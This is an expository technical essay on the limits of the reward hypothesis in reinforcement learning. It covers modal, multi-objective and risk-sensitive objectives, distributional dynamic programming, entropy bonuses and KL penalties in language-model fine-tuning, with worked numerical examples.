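Some requirements concern what an agent is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". They call such requirements modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

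An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as one that may also depend on the environment's transition probabilities. For example, it could give +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot return to the start.

An ordinary reward cannot always do the same, as an example with two buildings shows. Each building has a hall, where the robot starts, and a storeroom. The storeroom door opens from both sides in the first building but locks behind the robot in the second. Alice values each step of work in the storeroom at +1 if the robot could still get out and at −1 if it could not. In the first building, she therefore prefers a robot that enters the storeroom and works there forever to one that never leaves the hall. In the second, she prefers the robot that stays in the hall. But each robot produces the same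 history in both buildings, so an ordinary reward gives it the same value in both and must rank the two robots the same way.

Skalse and Abate's theorem generalizes the example. In any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does, because the designer can work out in advance what is possible there and set the reward values accordingly. But no ordinary reward gives the same ranking as the modal reward in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment never affects the ranking. Skalse and Abate consider a reward built for one environment unsatisfactory because the designer would have to list every state from which return is possible, and people use reinforcement learning largely for tasks in environments they do not know.

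This problem comes from an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make from the start, not from a violated axiom. They assume that a goal ranks histories without reference to the environment, but Alice's requirement makes the same history good in one building and bad in another. If the door had a light that showed whether it would open from inside, the histories would differ and an ordinary reward could depend on the light, though someone or something would still have to work out when to switch it on.

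Alice can sometimes replace the requirement with one about what actually happens. She could call the robot back at random moments and reward it for returning, so that a robot locked in the storeroom would lose reward. But the calls would interrupt its work and reveal a trap only after the robot had entered it.

Modal requirements can be more robust. A robot that learned in a simulator only to avoid unsafe states may pass very close to them, and may enter them in the real world if the simulator underestimates the danger. Requiring the robot to avoid states from which it could quickly become unsafe leaves a margin for such errors. Research on preventing side effects, such as irreversible damage to a robot's surroundings, also relies on comparing what remains possible.

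### Whether these goals refute the hypothesis

Skalse and Abate presented an early version of their results in 2022 under the title *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They argued that the hypothesis is false because there are natural, easily described tasks that no scalar Markov reward can express. In the later version, they claim only that such rewards have limitations.

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that these goals break a rationality axiom. Bowling and colleagues give this reply for constrained MDPs, which do not always fit their definition of goals and purposes. The reply is strongest there, because a goal that violates sequential consistency can make an agent abandon its own plan. But it implies that a regulator who limits average emissions has not stated a proper goal. The reply is weaker for strict priority, where only continuity fails and the agent can still plan consistently.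 The defender has to insist that every priority can be traded off against others, which may be true of most people, but consistency does not require it. For requirements about what stays possible, the defender has to stipulate that goals concern only what happens.

Under this reply, the hypothesis covers only the goals and purposes that satisfy the axioms and assumptions, rather than "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". This narrower claim is a theorem, but it is weaker than Sutton's original claim appears to be. Bowling and colleagues accept this and describe their result as neither a simple affirmation nor a refutation.

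Another reply is that suitable weights exist and are just hard to state. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley quote the statement in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They also recall Sutton telling them after a 2015 talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

This reply is partly right for strict priority. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between them. A large enough weight on safety makes even that difference outweigh any gain in speed, so the agent chooses the right policy. But how large the weight must be depends on the environment. If the smallest difference is a one-in-a-million chance of a crash and speed can add up to 10, the penalty for a crash must exceed 10 million. That penalty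 could be too low in an environment with smaller differences, and no finite weight is high enough for all environments. For constraints, the correct weight exists but may leave the agent indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that some compromises are not optimal under any weights. Suppose Alice's robot can also alternate between the gardens, but loses time carrying its tools, so that each garden gets 1.5. If the weights add up to 1, tending only the more heavily weighted garden is worth at least 2 and alternating is worth 1.5, so the robot will never alternate. On average this is no loss, because the coin-tossing policy gives each garden 2. But that policy neglects one garden completely every season, which Alice may find unacceptable.

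Alice's objection depends on whether she applies her rule before or after averaging. If she takes the worse garden in each season and then averages over seasons, alternating scores 1.5 and coin-tossing scores 0. If she averages first, coin-tossing scores 2. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns rules that average first, which can violate independence. If Alice applies her rule to each season and then averages, the result is an ordinary expected utility over histories. It satisfies all four vNM axioms, and a single reward can express it once the state records the running totals for both gardens.

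Vamplew and colleagues object that such a reward would be zero until the end of the season, when the totals are final, so learning would be slow. The designer can avoid this delay by including the totals in the state and rewarding the change in utility at every step, with a deduction when a total falls back below a threshold. They argue more convincingly that an agent that has to store the separate totals anyway might as well learn from the separate rewards, which contain more information than one combined number.

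Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single reward is an unsafe basis for artificial general intelligence. *Reward is enough* describes an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to build new technologies, found a corporation and persuade people to help. *Reward is enough* presents this as a sign of how much intelligence a simple reward can produce. Vamplew and colleagues consider the unlimited pursuit of a simple objective dangerous, and would add separate objectives for safety, law and social norms.

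The pebble collector is dangerous because its objective leaves out almost everything people care about. Splitting the objective into several rewards with the same omissions would not make it safer, but adding penalties for harm to a single reward would help somewhat. The example therefore supports including more in the objective, but not necessarily as separate numbers. Vamplew and colleagues give better, practical arguments for separate numbers. In their work on side effects, finding a safe policy for some problems took much more tuning with a single reward than with several. If laws or preferences change, an agent trained on one combined reward has to learn a new policy, while an agent that has learned separate returns can prepare policies for many possible trade-offs in advance. Separate returns also make it possible to explain a choice in terms of how much time the agent gave up for how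 much safety. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that this approach needs more computation and that its algorithms are less mature.

### Choosing a specification

The choice between weights, constraints and strict priorities depends largely on what the designer can specify about the goal. Weights are suitable if the designer can name an exchange rate, such as how many minutes of delay are worth a given amount of energy, and they keep all the standard theory and algorithms. A constraint is suitable if the designer knows a limit but not a rate, and can tolerate randomness and a policy that depends on the starting point. A strict priority is suitable if no rate would be acceptable and ties on the higher objective are common enough for the lower one to matter.

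Shakerinava and colleagues compare a penalty, a strict priority and a constraint on the problem of finding a short path past a dangerous area. With a penalty for time spent in the area, the agent may cut through a corner of it. With a strict priority on safety, the agent goes around it. With a constraint, the agent cuts through the corner if the limit is above zero and goes around if the limit is exactly zero.

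Richer specifications can express more goals. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. These include constrained MDPs and imitation of an expert, and the paper shows that no fixed Markov reward can express the whole class. Satinder Singh co-authored both this paper and *Reward is enough*. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards for two kinds of task: reaching a target while always avoiding a hazard, and reaching two separate targets. It breaks each task into simpler problems with their own Bellman equations. In one simulation, a fighter jet learns to enter a given airspace without crashing afterwards.

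*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can. The most expressive ones, such as an arbitrary ranking of policies, can express everything the rest can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no one can optimize them efficiently in general. None of the more practical ones is the most expressive overall, because reward machines, temporal logic, average reward, non-linear functions of the expected return, and rewards with an added term for the policy's own action probabilities can each express a task that the others cannot.

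The original Left–Right example shows how such gaps arise. The average reward is 1 if the agent has any positive probability of crossing at each step, and 0 if it never crosses. A discounted return changes gradually as that probability approaches 0, so no discounted reward can reproduce this jump, even with a reward machine.

Subramani and colleagues advise practitioners to know several formalisms and choose one that suits the task. However, their comparison allows a new specification for each environment, so an ordinary reward counts as able to express Alice's wish that the robot should always be able to leave the storeroom, because she can write a different reward for each building. A designer who does not yet know the building needs a single specification that expresses this wish whether or not the door locks.

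## Handling attitudes to risk

Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2 million or nothing, although the gamble pays $1 million on average. Skalse and Abate use this choice to explain why a designer might want a risk-averse agent. One common method is to apply a concave function, which rises ever more slowly, to the total return and maximize the expected result. Another is to maximize the expected return minus a penalty for variance. The two methods break different axioms, although people often treat them as the same idea because both make a spread-out return less attractive. Adding a record of the past to the state fully repairs only the violation caused by the concave function.

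### A concave utility of the return

Suppose an agent maximizes the expected square root of its undiscounted return. A guaranteed return of 4 has a utility of 2. An even chance of 9 or 0 has a higher mean return, 4.5, but an expected utility of only (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so the agent takes the guaranteed 4. The agent is maximizing an expected utility over histories, so its preferences satisfy all four vNM axioms.

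Now suppose the agent has already earned 16. The certain 4 brings its total to 20, with a utility of about 4.47. The gamble brings it to 25 or leaves it at 16, with an expected utility of (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5, so the agent now gambles. The 16 is common to both options, yet it has reversed the agent's preference, which violates memorylessness. Taking more risk as one gets richer is not irrational, but a Markov reward can express this only if the state records the running total.

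Exponential utility avoids this problem. Take u = 1 − 2^(−G), where G is the undiscounted return. The first unit of return adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, so the agent is clearly risk-averse. Earning 1 first and G afterwards has the utility ½ + ½u(G), which is a reward of ½ followed by a discount of ½. In general, for u = 1 − e^(−βG) with β > 0,

u(r + G) = (1 − e^(−βr)) + e^(−βr) u(G).

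This is the form in the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues, with a discount of e^(−βr) for a step that earns r. If no step loses anything, the discount never exceeds 1 and the preferences satisfy all five axioms. A step with a loss has a discount above 1, which is consistent with memorylessness but exceeds their cap on discounts. The reward hypothesis therefore covers some risk-averse goals, but this one requires the agent to be equally cautious however much it has already earned.

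### A penalty on variance

Now let the agent maximize

E[G] − κ Var(G),

where κ is the weight of the penalty. A sure 2 scores 2 and a sure 0 scores 0. An even chance of 2 or 0 has mean 1 and variance 1, so it scores 1 − κ. With κ = 1.5 this is −0.5, which is worse than a sure 0. The agent would refuse a free ticket that pays 2 or nothing.

This violates independence. The agent prefers a sure 2 to a sure 0, so it should still prefer the first option after each is mixed equally with a sure 0. The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is still a sure 0, but the agent prefers the second. With a smaller weight κ, the same violation occurs at larger prizes. An even chance of x or 0 scores x/2 − κx²/4, which is negative once x exceeds 2/κ.

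Bowling and colleagues discuss the penalty through a task with two steps. Chance first pays 0 or 1, and then the agent picks a further 0 or 1. If the two payments by chance are equally likely, the four deterministic policies have these scores:

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score with κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pick the opposite of what chance paid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
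| Always pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pick the same as chance paid | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Always picking 1 scores 1.5 − κ/4, so cancelling the earlier luck is best whenever κ is above 2. The agent must remember the earlier luck to cancel it. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that needs no memory, so no Markov reward on the original states can make cancelling the only optimal policy.

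Bowling and colleagues conclude that the penalty violates temporal γ-indifference, and that the designer can overcome this by enlarging the state. Both claims are true. If the state records the random payoff, a reward of 1 for picking the opposite makes the right policy optimal. But the free ticket involves no sequence of steps, so an axiom about time cannot be the only one that fails there. They connect independence with risk aversion elsewhere in the paper, but not in their diagnosis of this example.

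Enlarging the state does not remove the violation of independence. At κ = 2, always picking 1 and cancelling the luck both score 1. If the agent tosses a coin beforehand to decide which policy to follow, its return is 1 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. This return has mean 1.25 and variance 0.1875, so the score is only 0.875. Under any reward, however much the state records, a mixture of two equally good policies is as good as either. A reward on the enlarged state can therefore identify the best policy without ranking all policies correctly.

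The penalty also makes the agent abandon its plan to give up an additional reward of 1. Once chance has paid 1, the agent can finish with a return of either 2 or 1. Both are certain, so an agent that applies the penalty afresh takes the additional reward and finishes with 2. It would keep to its plan only if it still took into account the branch in which chance paid 0, which would violate sequential consistency. An agent that maximizes an increasing utility of its return avoids this conflict because it would never plan to give up the additional reward.

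### Why rewriting the reward does not help

Skalse and Abate prove that, under a fixed discount of at least 0.5, a designer cannot produce a concave utility of the return by writing a different Markov reward for the same states. If two rewards rank all histories in the same order by return, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This excludes exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities of the return.

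Suppose utility is the square root of the return and γ = 0.9. Two histories with returns of 0 and 4 then have utilities of 0 and 2, a gap of 2. Adding a first step with zero reward to both changes the returns to 0 and 3.6. Under a Markov reward with the same discount, the gap in utility would have to shrink to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but it is √3.6, or about 1.90.

This result is consistent with the exponential example above, where the discount varied with the amount earned. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the limit of 0.5 is necessary, but designers rarely choose a lower discount. A more important assumption is that the two rewards agree on every sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines what the agent has earned, so a suitable reward can produce any transformation of the return. Skalse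 and Abate object to such a reward because it is tailored to one environment, the same objection they raise for modal requirements.

### What dynamic programming can optimize

An objective that no Markov reward expresses might still have a Bellman equation of its own. As mentioned earlier, Marthe and colleagues found that, in undiscounted tasks of fixed length, the only expected utilities that do are linear or exponential. Their proof considers the most generous version of dynamic programming, which stores the entire distribution of future returns in each state instead of a single value. It still works backwards, keeping only the best action in each state, and this imposes two requirements on the objective:

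- *Independence.* If one return distribution is better than another, mixing each with the same third distribution must not reverse the order. Otherwise the best choice in one state could depend on what happens in states the agent might have reached instead.
- *Translation.* Adding the same amount to every return must not reverse the order. Otherwise the best choice could depend on what the agent has already earned.

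By the vNM theorem, a continuous objective that meets the first requirement ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function f. The second requires f(x + c) to rank lotteries as f(x) does for every constant c, so the two functions can differ only in origin and scale. The only increasing functions with this property are linear and exponential. The result therefore covers every continuous objective, up to relabelling of the scores, and storing whole distributions adds no objectives to the list.

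Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one. Researchers have known since the 1980s how to calculate the variance of a policy's return recursively, by tracking the mean and the mean square together. Other summaries of the return require an approximation of its whole distribution. Marthe and colleagues find that representing each distribution by a fixed number of equally weighted points produces an error that grows at most with the square of the number of steps. In a test with 70 steps and 1,000 points, their bound was about twice the actual error.

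Discounting removes the advantage of exponential utility. The return is now r + γG, and

e^(−β(r + γG)) = e^(−βr) × e^(−βγG).

The reward r still contributes only a constant factor, but the agent's caution for the rest of the task falls from β to βγ. After h steps, its caution is βγʰ. With γ = 0.9, the agent has only about 12 percent of its original caution after 20 steps. (Marthe and colleagues print the exponent as −h, which would make caution grow.) Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel showed in 1987 how to plan with a utility that changes at each step in this way, though the resulting policy depends on the time.

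### Carrying the running return

The translation requirement disappears if the agent knows what it has earned. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this idea in 2011 for one particular measure of risk. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop it into a general method. They add a number called the stock to the state. It starts at a value c that the designer chooses, and each reward r changes it to

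(c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ puts the stock on the same scale as returns measured from the next step. If the agent needs a discounted return of 3, its stock starts at −3. With γ = 0.9, a first reward of 1 changes the stock to (−3 + 1)/0.9 ≈ −2.22, because the agent now needs a return of about 2.22 from the next step onwards.

For undiscounted tasks of fixed length, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that distributional dynamic programming with the stock can optimize any expected utility of the return, including the square root. They also show how to convert the utility into an ordinary reward. Without discounting, the reward for a step is the utility of the new total minus the utility of the old one. With the square root, moving from 0 to 4 earns 2, and moving from 16 to 20 earns about 0.47. This is the same change-in-utility construction as before, except that the reward depends on one number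 instead of the entire history. The formula is the same in every environment, so it avoids Skalse and Abate's objection to rewards tailored to a known tree.

With discounting, multiplying all returns by γ must also leave unchanged which distribution is better. The negative distance from a target, −|x|, meets this condition, but exponential utility does not. For endless tasks, the proof also requires that the utility change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in return. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example without this property, in which an agent earns 1 when it stops and nothing while it waits, and aims to maximize the probability of a return above 0. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, so a method that compares one step at a time may wait forever and earn nothing.

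Dynamic programming with the stock can also optimize a few objectives that are not expected utilities. For example, the designer may consider all policies with any chance of a negative return equally unacceptable. This objective satisfies only half of the independence axiom, because two policies that each have a 10 percent chance of following a disastrous branch are equally unacceptable however different they are otherwise. The method can optimize this objective in undiscounted tasks of fixed length, but no reward can express the objective, even with the stock in the state. For endless discounted tasks, only expected utilities meet the conditions in the proofs.

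### Searching for the right target

Many risk managers use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases. It violates independence, as an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues shows for τ = ½. A sure 0 has a CVaR of 0, and an even chance of −1 or 2 has a CVaR of −1. Mixing each equally with a sure 2 reverses their order. The first mixture gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its CVaR is still 0. The second gives −1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.5, the average of −1 and 2.

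Bäuerle and Ott found a way to optimize conditional value at risk. The designer fixes a threshold and penalizes only the expected amount by which the return falls below it. This objective is an expected utility, so it can be optimized by adding the reward accumulated so far to the state. An outer search then finds the best threshold.

The same trick works for variance, because Var(G) is the smallest value of E[(G − m)²] over all targets m. The penalized score is therefore the largest value over m of

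E[G − κ(G − m)²].

For each fixed m, this is an expected utility. In the two-step task with κ = 3, the best target is m = 1. After a payment of 1, picking 0 is worth 1 and picking 1 is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent picks 0 to offset the first payment and has no reason to abandon the plan that was best at the start. But the best target depends on the task and the starting point, so this method does not give a single reward that ranks all policies as the variance penalty does.

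In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) list a similar quadratic utility for the variance penalty but flatten it beyond its peak, so that a higher return never lowers the utility. This changes the objective when some outcomes lie far above the mean. For the free ticket with κ = 1.5, their formula gives about 0.17 instead of −0.5, so the agent accepts the ticket. The flattened version is probably better for a designer who dislikes variance but does not want an agent to throw money away.

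### Tests with a learning agent

Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN to test the method without a known model of the environment. DηN adds the stock to a deep-learning algorithm that estimates return distributions. In a four-by-four grid, the agent could repeatedly collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. They trained one network per run and used it to target eight different returns by changing the agent's starting stock. Over 30 runs, the average error never exceeded 0.15. With a target of 7, the agent's average return was 6.95.

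A second grid offered a safe reward of 1 and a riskier route to a reward of 3. The agent mostly took the safe reward when τ was small and chose the riskier route more often as τ grew. Some attempts ended with a return of 0, which is bad at any level of caution. Small errors in the estimated distributions had made all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random.

In the video game Pong, the agent averaged a return of 1.90 when the target was 2 and −3.97 when it was −4, but only 2.26 when it was 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few high scores. They also had to cut each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after a minute changes the discounted return by only 0.07, so later play hardly affects the objective. The method also needed training data with varied stocks, so they rewrote recorded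 play as if it had begun with other stocks.

### Discounting and risk together

The best plan can depend jointly on how an agent discounts and how much risk it accepts. Moghimi and colleagues illustrate this with six targets, each of which pays one of two equally likely amounts or a fixed sum:

| Target | Payoff | Step at which it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 5 |
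| 4 | 20 | 7 |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 9 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 11 |

They compare exponential discounting at 0.8 per step with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at step t the weight 1/(1 + t). A risk-neutral agent chooses an earlier target under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting (1 instead of 2), but cautious agents choose later ones. A moderately cautious agent, with an exponential utility, chooses target 5 instead of 3, and a very cautious one chooses 6 instead of 4. The hyperbolic weights fall faster at first, halving between steps 1 and 3, but more slowly later. Between steps 7 and 11 they fall by a third, while the exponential weights fall by 59 percent.

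Moghimi and colleagues let the policy depend on the time as well as the stock. This removes the condition about multiplying returns by γ, so exponential utility can be used again. They prove that, in tasks of fixed length, backward induction then finds an optimal policy for any discount weights that never increase and any objective that satisfies the mixing condition.

In simulated investment problems, the risk-averse agents chose safer portfolios and tended to secure an early financial goal as soon as they could afford it. The larger experiment compared two risk-neutral agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games, so it tested the handling of time rather than risk. One agent kept to the discount weights set at the start of the game, and the other restarted them at every step. The first scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 percent over three runs per game.

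For endless tasks, they prove that an agent with a smooth, increasing utility of its discounted return eventually becomes nearly risk-neutral, because later rewards are too small for the utility's curvature to matter. With exponential utility, β = 1, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, their bound implies that an agent that switches to a risk-neutral policy after 50 steps loses at most about 0.0003. This is convenient for computation but odd as a description of caution, because a person who fears a large loss today may be just as afraid of one a year later.

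### Recursive preferences

Economists have a way to keep caution constant over time. Instead of applying a utility to the whole return, they apply it afresh at each step to the uncertain value of the future:

V = r + γ CE(V′),

where V′ is the value at the next step and CE(V′) is its certainty equivalent, the certain amount that is exactly as good. Haskell traces such recursive preferences to Koopmans and to David Kreps and Evan Porteus, who extended the approach to lotteries that unfold over time.

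With the recursion, the value of a gamble depends on when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose a prize of 4 or 0, with equal probability, arrives in two steps. Let γ = 0.5, and use the utility 1 − 2^(−x) to calculate certainty equivalents. If the agent learns the outcome after one step, the prize is worth 2 or 0 at that point, with a certainty equivalent of about 0.68, or 0.34 after discounting to the present. If it learns the outcome only when the prize arrives, the certainty equivalent is about 0.91, or 0.23 after discounting by two steps. The agent prefers to know early, although it cannot use the information and the chances of each payment are the same. Applying the same utility to the discounted return instead gives a certainty equivalent of about 0.42 in both cases.

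Some people want to learn an uncertain outcome early, and others would rather not. An expected utility of the return cannot represent either preference. An expected utility over histories could, but only if the histories included the arrival of the news and the designer gave that news its own value.

The central axiom in Haskell's theory of history-dependent preferences is a form of dynamic consistency. It requires that if one plan's continuation is at least as good as another's in every state that may come next, the first plan is at least as good now. The variance penalty violates this axiom in the two-step task. Whatever the random payment turns out to be, picking 1 is at least as good as cancelling once the payment is known, but before then the agent prefers the plan to cancel.

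Under this and several other axioms, Haskell proves that preferences have a recursive form with two parts. One combines present consumption with the value of the future, and the other reduces an uncertain future to a single value. Both may depend on the history. Haskell also derives a Bellman equation that replaces the full history with the smallest sufficient memory, and gives conditions under which the equation yields a policy as good as any based on the full history. Under further conditions, this memory splits into two parts, one affecting beliefs and attitudes to risk, the other affecting tastes and patience.

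The square-root agent needs to remember its running total. But Haskell's rule, which merges histories only if they are equally good, can preserve more information than an agent needs to choose its next action. With an undiscounted exponential utility, a history that has earned 16 is better than one that has earned nothing, so the rule keeps them separate even though the best next action is the same after both.

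## Checking what entropy terms and learned rewards do to the objective

The objectives so far depend only on the histories a policy produces. Many training methods add a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for example, maximizes the return plus an entropy bonus for acting unpredictably. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model, and they may also learn the reward from people's comparisons of responses.

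### The entropy bonus

The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and ln n if it picks among n actions with equal probability. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds λH(π) to the reward at every step. The weight λ is the temperature. Engineers use the bonus because it encourages exploration and tends to make learning faster and more robust.

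Let Q(a) be the reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows. The best probabilities are then proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the softmax or Boltzmann policy, and the value of the state is

V = λ ln Σ exp(Q(a)/λ).

Replacing the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation with this expression gives the soft Bellman equation. As λ approaches 0, V approaches the ordinary maximum.

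Suppose a state offers two actions worth 1 each, and λ = 1. Its value is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. By the independence axiom, any lottery over two things worth 1 is worth 1, whatever the odds. The difference affects behaviour, because the agent prefers this state to one whose only action is worth 1.5, and so gives up half a unit of reward to have a choice between two equally good actions.

Keeping the softmax policy but dropping the bonus causes a different problem, which is that an additional action can make the agent worse off. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, softmax picks the worse one 27 percent of the time, for an average of 0.73. An agent without the worse action would get 1. With the bonus, the state with both actions is worth 1.31.

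### Separating chance from choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, reconciles the entropy bonus with expected utility by limiting where the independence axiom applies. The agent has to accept whatever next state the environment determines, so a lottery over those states is worth the average of its outcomes. But when the agent picks an action, its options may be worth more than a fixed lottery over the same results because it could still change its mind.

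In this theory, the vNM axioms cover only lotteries over "base prospects", each of which is a starting state and a deterministic policy. Together with dynamic consistency, they yield a reward and a discount for each state and action, as in the 2019 theorem that covers the cliff walker. They say nothing about the value of a state in which the agent itself randomizes. Pitis assumes that chance still averages over the values of such states, and adds four conditions on choice. Two of them are forms of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):

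- *Policy IIA.* The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, whatever else is available.
- *Value IIA.* An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
- *Policy monotonicity.* A better action has a higher probability.
- *Value monotonicity.* Improving an action never lowers the value of the choice.

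When there are at least three actions, all these conditions hold if and only if the agent follows the softmax policy at some positive temperature and its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

The argument for softmax goes back to Duncan Luce in 1959. Suppose a is worth d₁ more than b, and b is worth d₂ more than c. The ratio of a's probability to c's is the ratio of a's to b's times the ratio of b's to c's. By Policy IIA, it also depends only on d₁ + d₂. The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponential.

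Pitis gives a new argument for the bonus. By Value IIA, removing an action with probability p from a set lowers the set's value by an amount f(p) that depends only on p. The value of a set must also not depend on the order in which we add its actions, and Pitis shows that f(p) must then be −λ ln(1 − p). In the example, each action has probability ½ and λ = 1, so removing one lowers the value by ln 2. The remaining action is worth 1, so the pair is worth 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69.

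The argument relies heavily on Value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. Ordinary averaging violates it. If all actions are equally good, removing one loses no value, but its probability still depends on how many actions there are. The ordinary Bellman equation fails because it gives every inferior action the same probability, zero. Pitis concludes that choosing between the two equations is a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose.

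The theorem assumes that having a choice is valuable, as Pitis acknowledges. The justification is that an agent with options can adapt, but this fits the formula poorly. Having two interchangeable actions doesn't help an agent adapt, yet the formula gives them the largest bonus that two actions can receive. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what a designer accepts by using softmax than for justifying its use.

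### Near-duplicates and the choice of temperature

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails when some actions are nearly the same. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the paraphrases together 91 percent of the probability and the one different response 9 percent. The paraphrases also distort the values. At λ = 1, with each response worth 1, the choice among all 11 is worth 3.40, while a choice between two different responses is worth 1.69.

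One remedy is the nested logit model from economics, in which the agent first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within it. A separate parameter controls how much adding members to a group raises its probability. At a middle setting, the ten paraphrases count as √10 responses instead of ten, and their share falls to 76 percent.

IIA can also fail for a sensible agent whose actions are all different. Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best. Suppose that a is worth 2 or 5 and b is worth 0 or 4, with independent even chances. Then a is better in three cases out of four, so the agent picks a and b in a ratio of 3 to 1. If we add an action that is certainly worth 3, it is the best when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, and the ratio of a to b falls to 2 to 1.

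No axiom fixes the temperature λ, so the scale of the rewards now matters, even though a vNM utility has no natural unit. If two actions differ in value by 1.6 dollars and λ = 1, softmax picks the better one 83 percent of the time. If the designer enters the same amounts in cents and leaves λ at 1, softmax picks the better one almost always. Only the ratio of the rewards to λ affects the policy, so tuning both is redundant.

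When discounts can exceed 1, a high temperature can leave the soft Bellman equation with no finite solution, because softmax gives every action some probability. In one of Pitis's examples, a single state offers a safe action with a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and a risky one with a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. Always taking the safe action is worth 20, but above a temperature of about 2.6, the equation has no finite solution. Horizon continuity, the 2019 axiom that keeps the distant future from dominating, excludes this environment because each risky action doubles the weight of the future.

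### The penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers first train a language model on a prediction loss, the log loss for the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning comes later. In the simplest case the prompt is the context and the whole response y is a single action, so the problem is a contextual bandit. A common objective is

E[r(y)] − λ KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

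Here π₀ is the reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces the penalty to control theory and to a 2017 proposal for preserving what a model learned in pretraining. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which a learned reward is reliable.

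To find the optimum, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/λ) and rescaled.

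Suppose the reference gives a bad answer with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and λ = 0.5. The optimal policy weights the answers by 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so it gives the good answer with a probability of only about 0.45. More training would not raise this probability. Reaching 0.9 would require a λ of about 0.23. With λ = 0.5, the unchanged reference scores 0.1, higher than a model that always gives the good answer, which scores 1 − 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ −0.15.

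The penalty has two parts:

−λ KL(π‖π₀) = λ Σ π(y) ln π₀(y) + λH(π).

The first term is an ordinary expected reward, where the reward is λ times the log probability of the response under the reference. The second is the entropy bonus, so the penalized objective violates independence in the same way. But it treats near-duplicates better, because if all rewards are equal, a set of paraphrases keeps the total probability the reference gave it, regardless of how many paraphrases it contains.

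Like a discount factor, the penalty can be part of the goal or an aid to training. If it is meant to guard against errors in the reward, it does so only indirectly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy confined to a smaller region still maximizes the wrong reward. *ARMOR* (2026) adds that the penalty applies to responses that are unlikely under the reference but not to the loss of good ones. A model that drops everything except a shortcut to which the reference assigned probability ½ incurs a penalty of only λ ln 2, or about 0.03 if λ = 0.04.

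### Fitting a reward to comparisons

If no program can check a response, developers often ask people which of two responses is better. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that y beats y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

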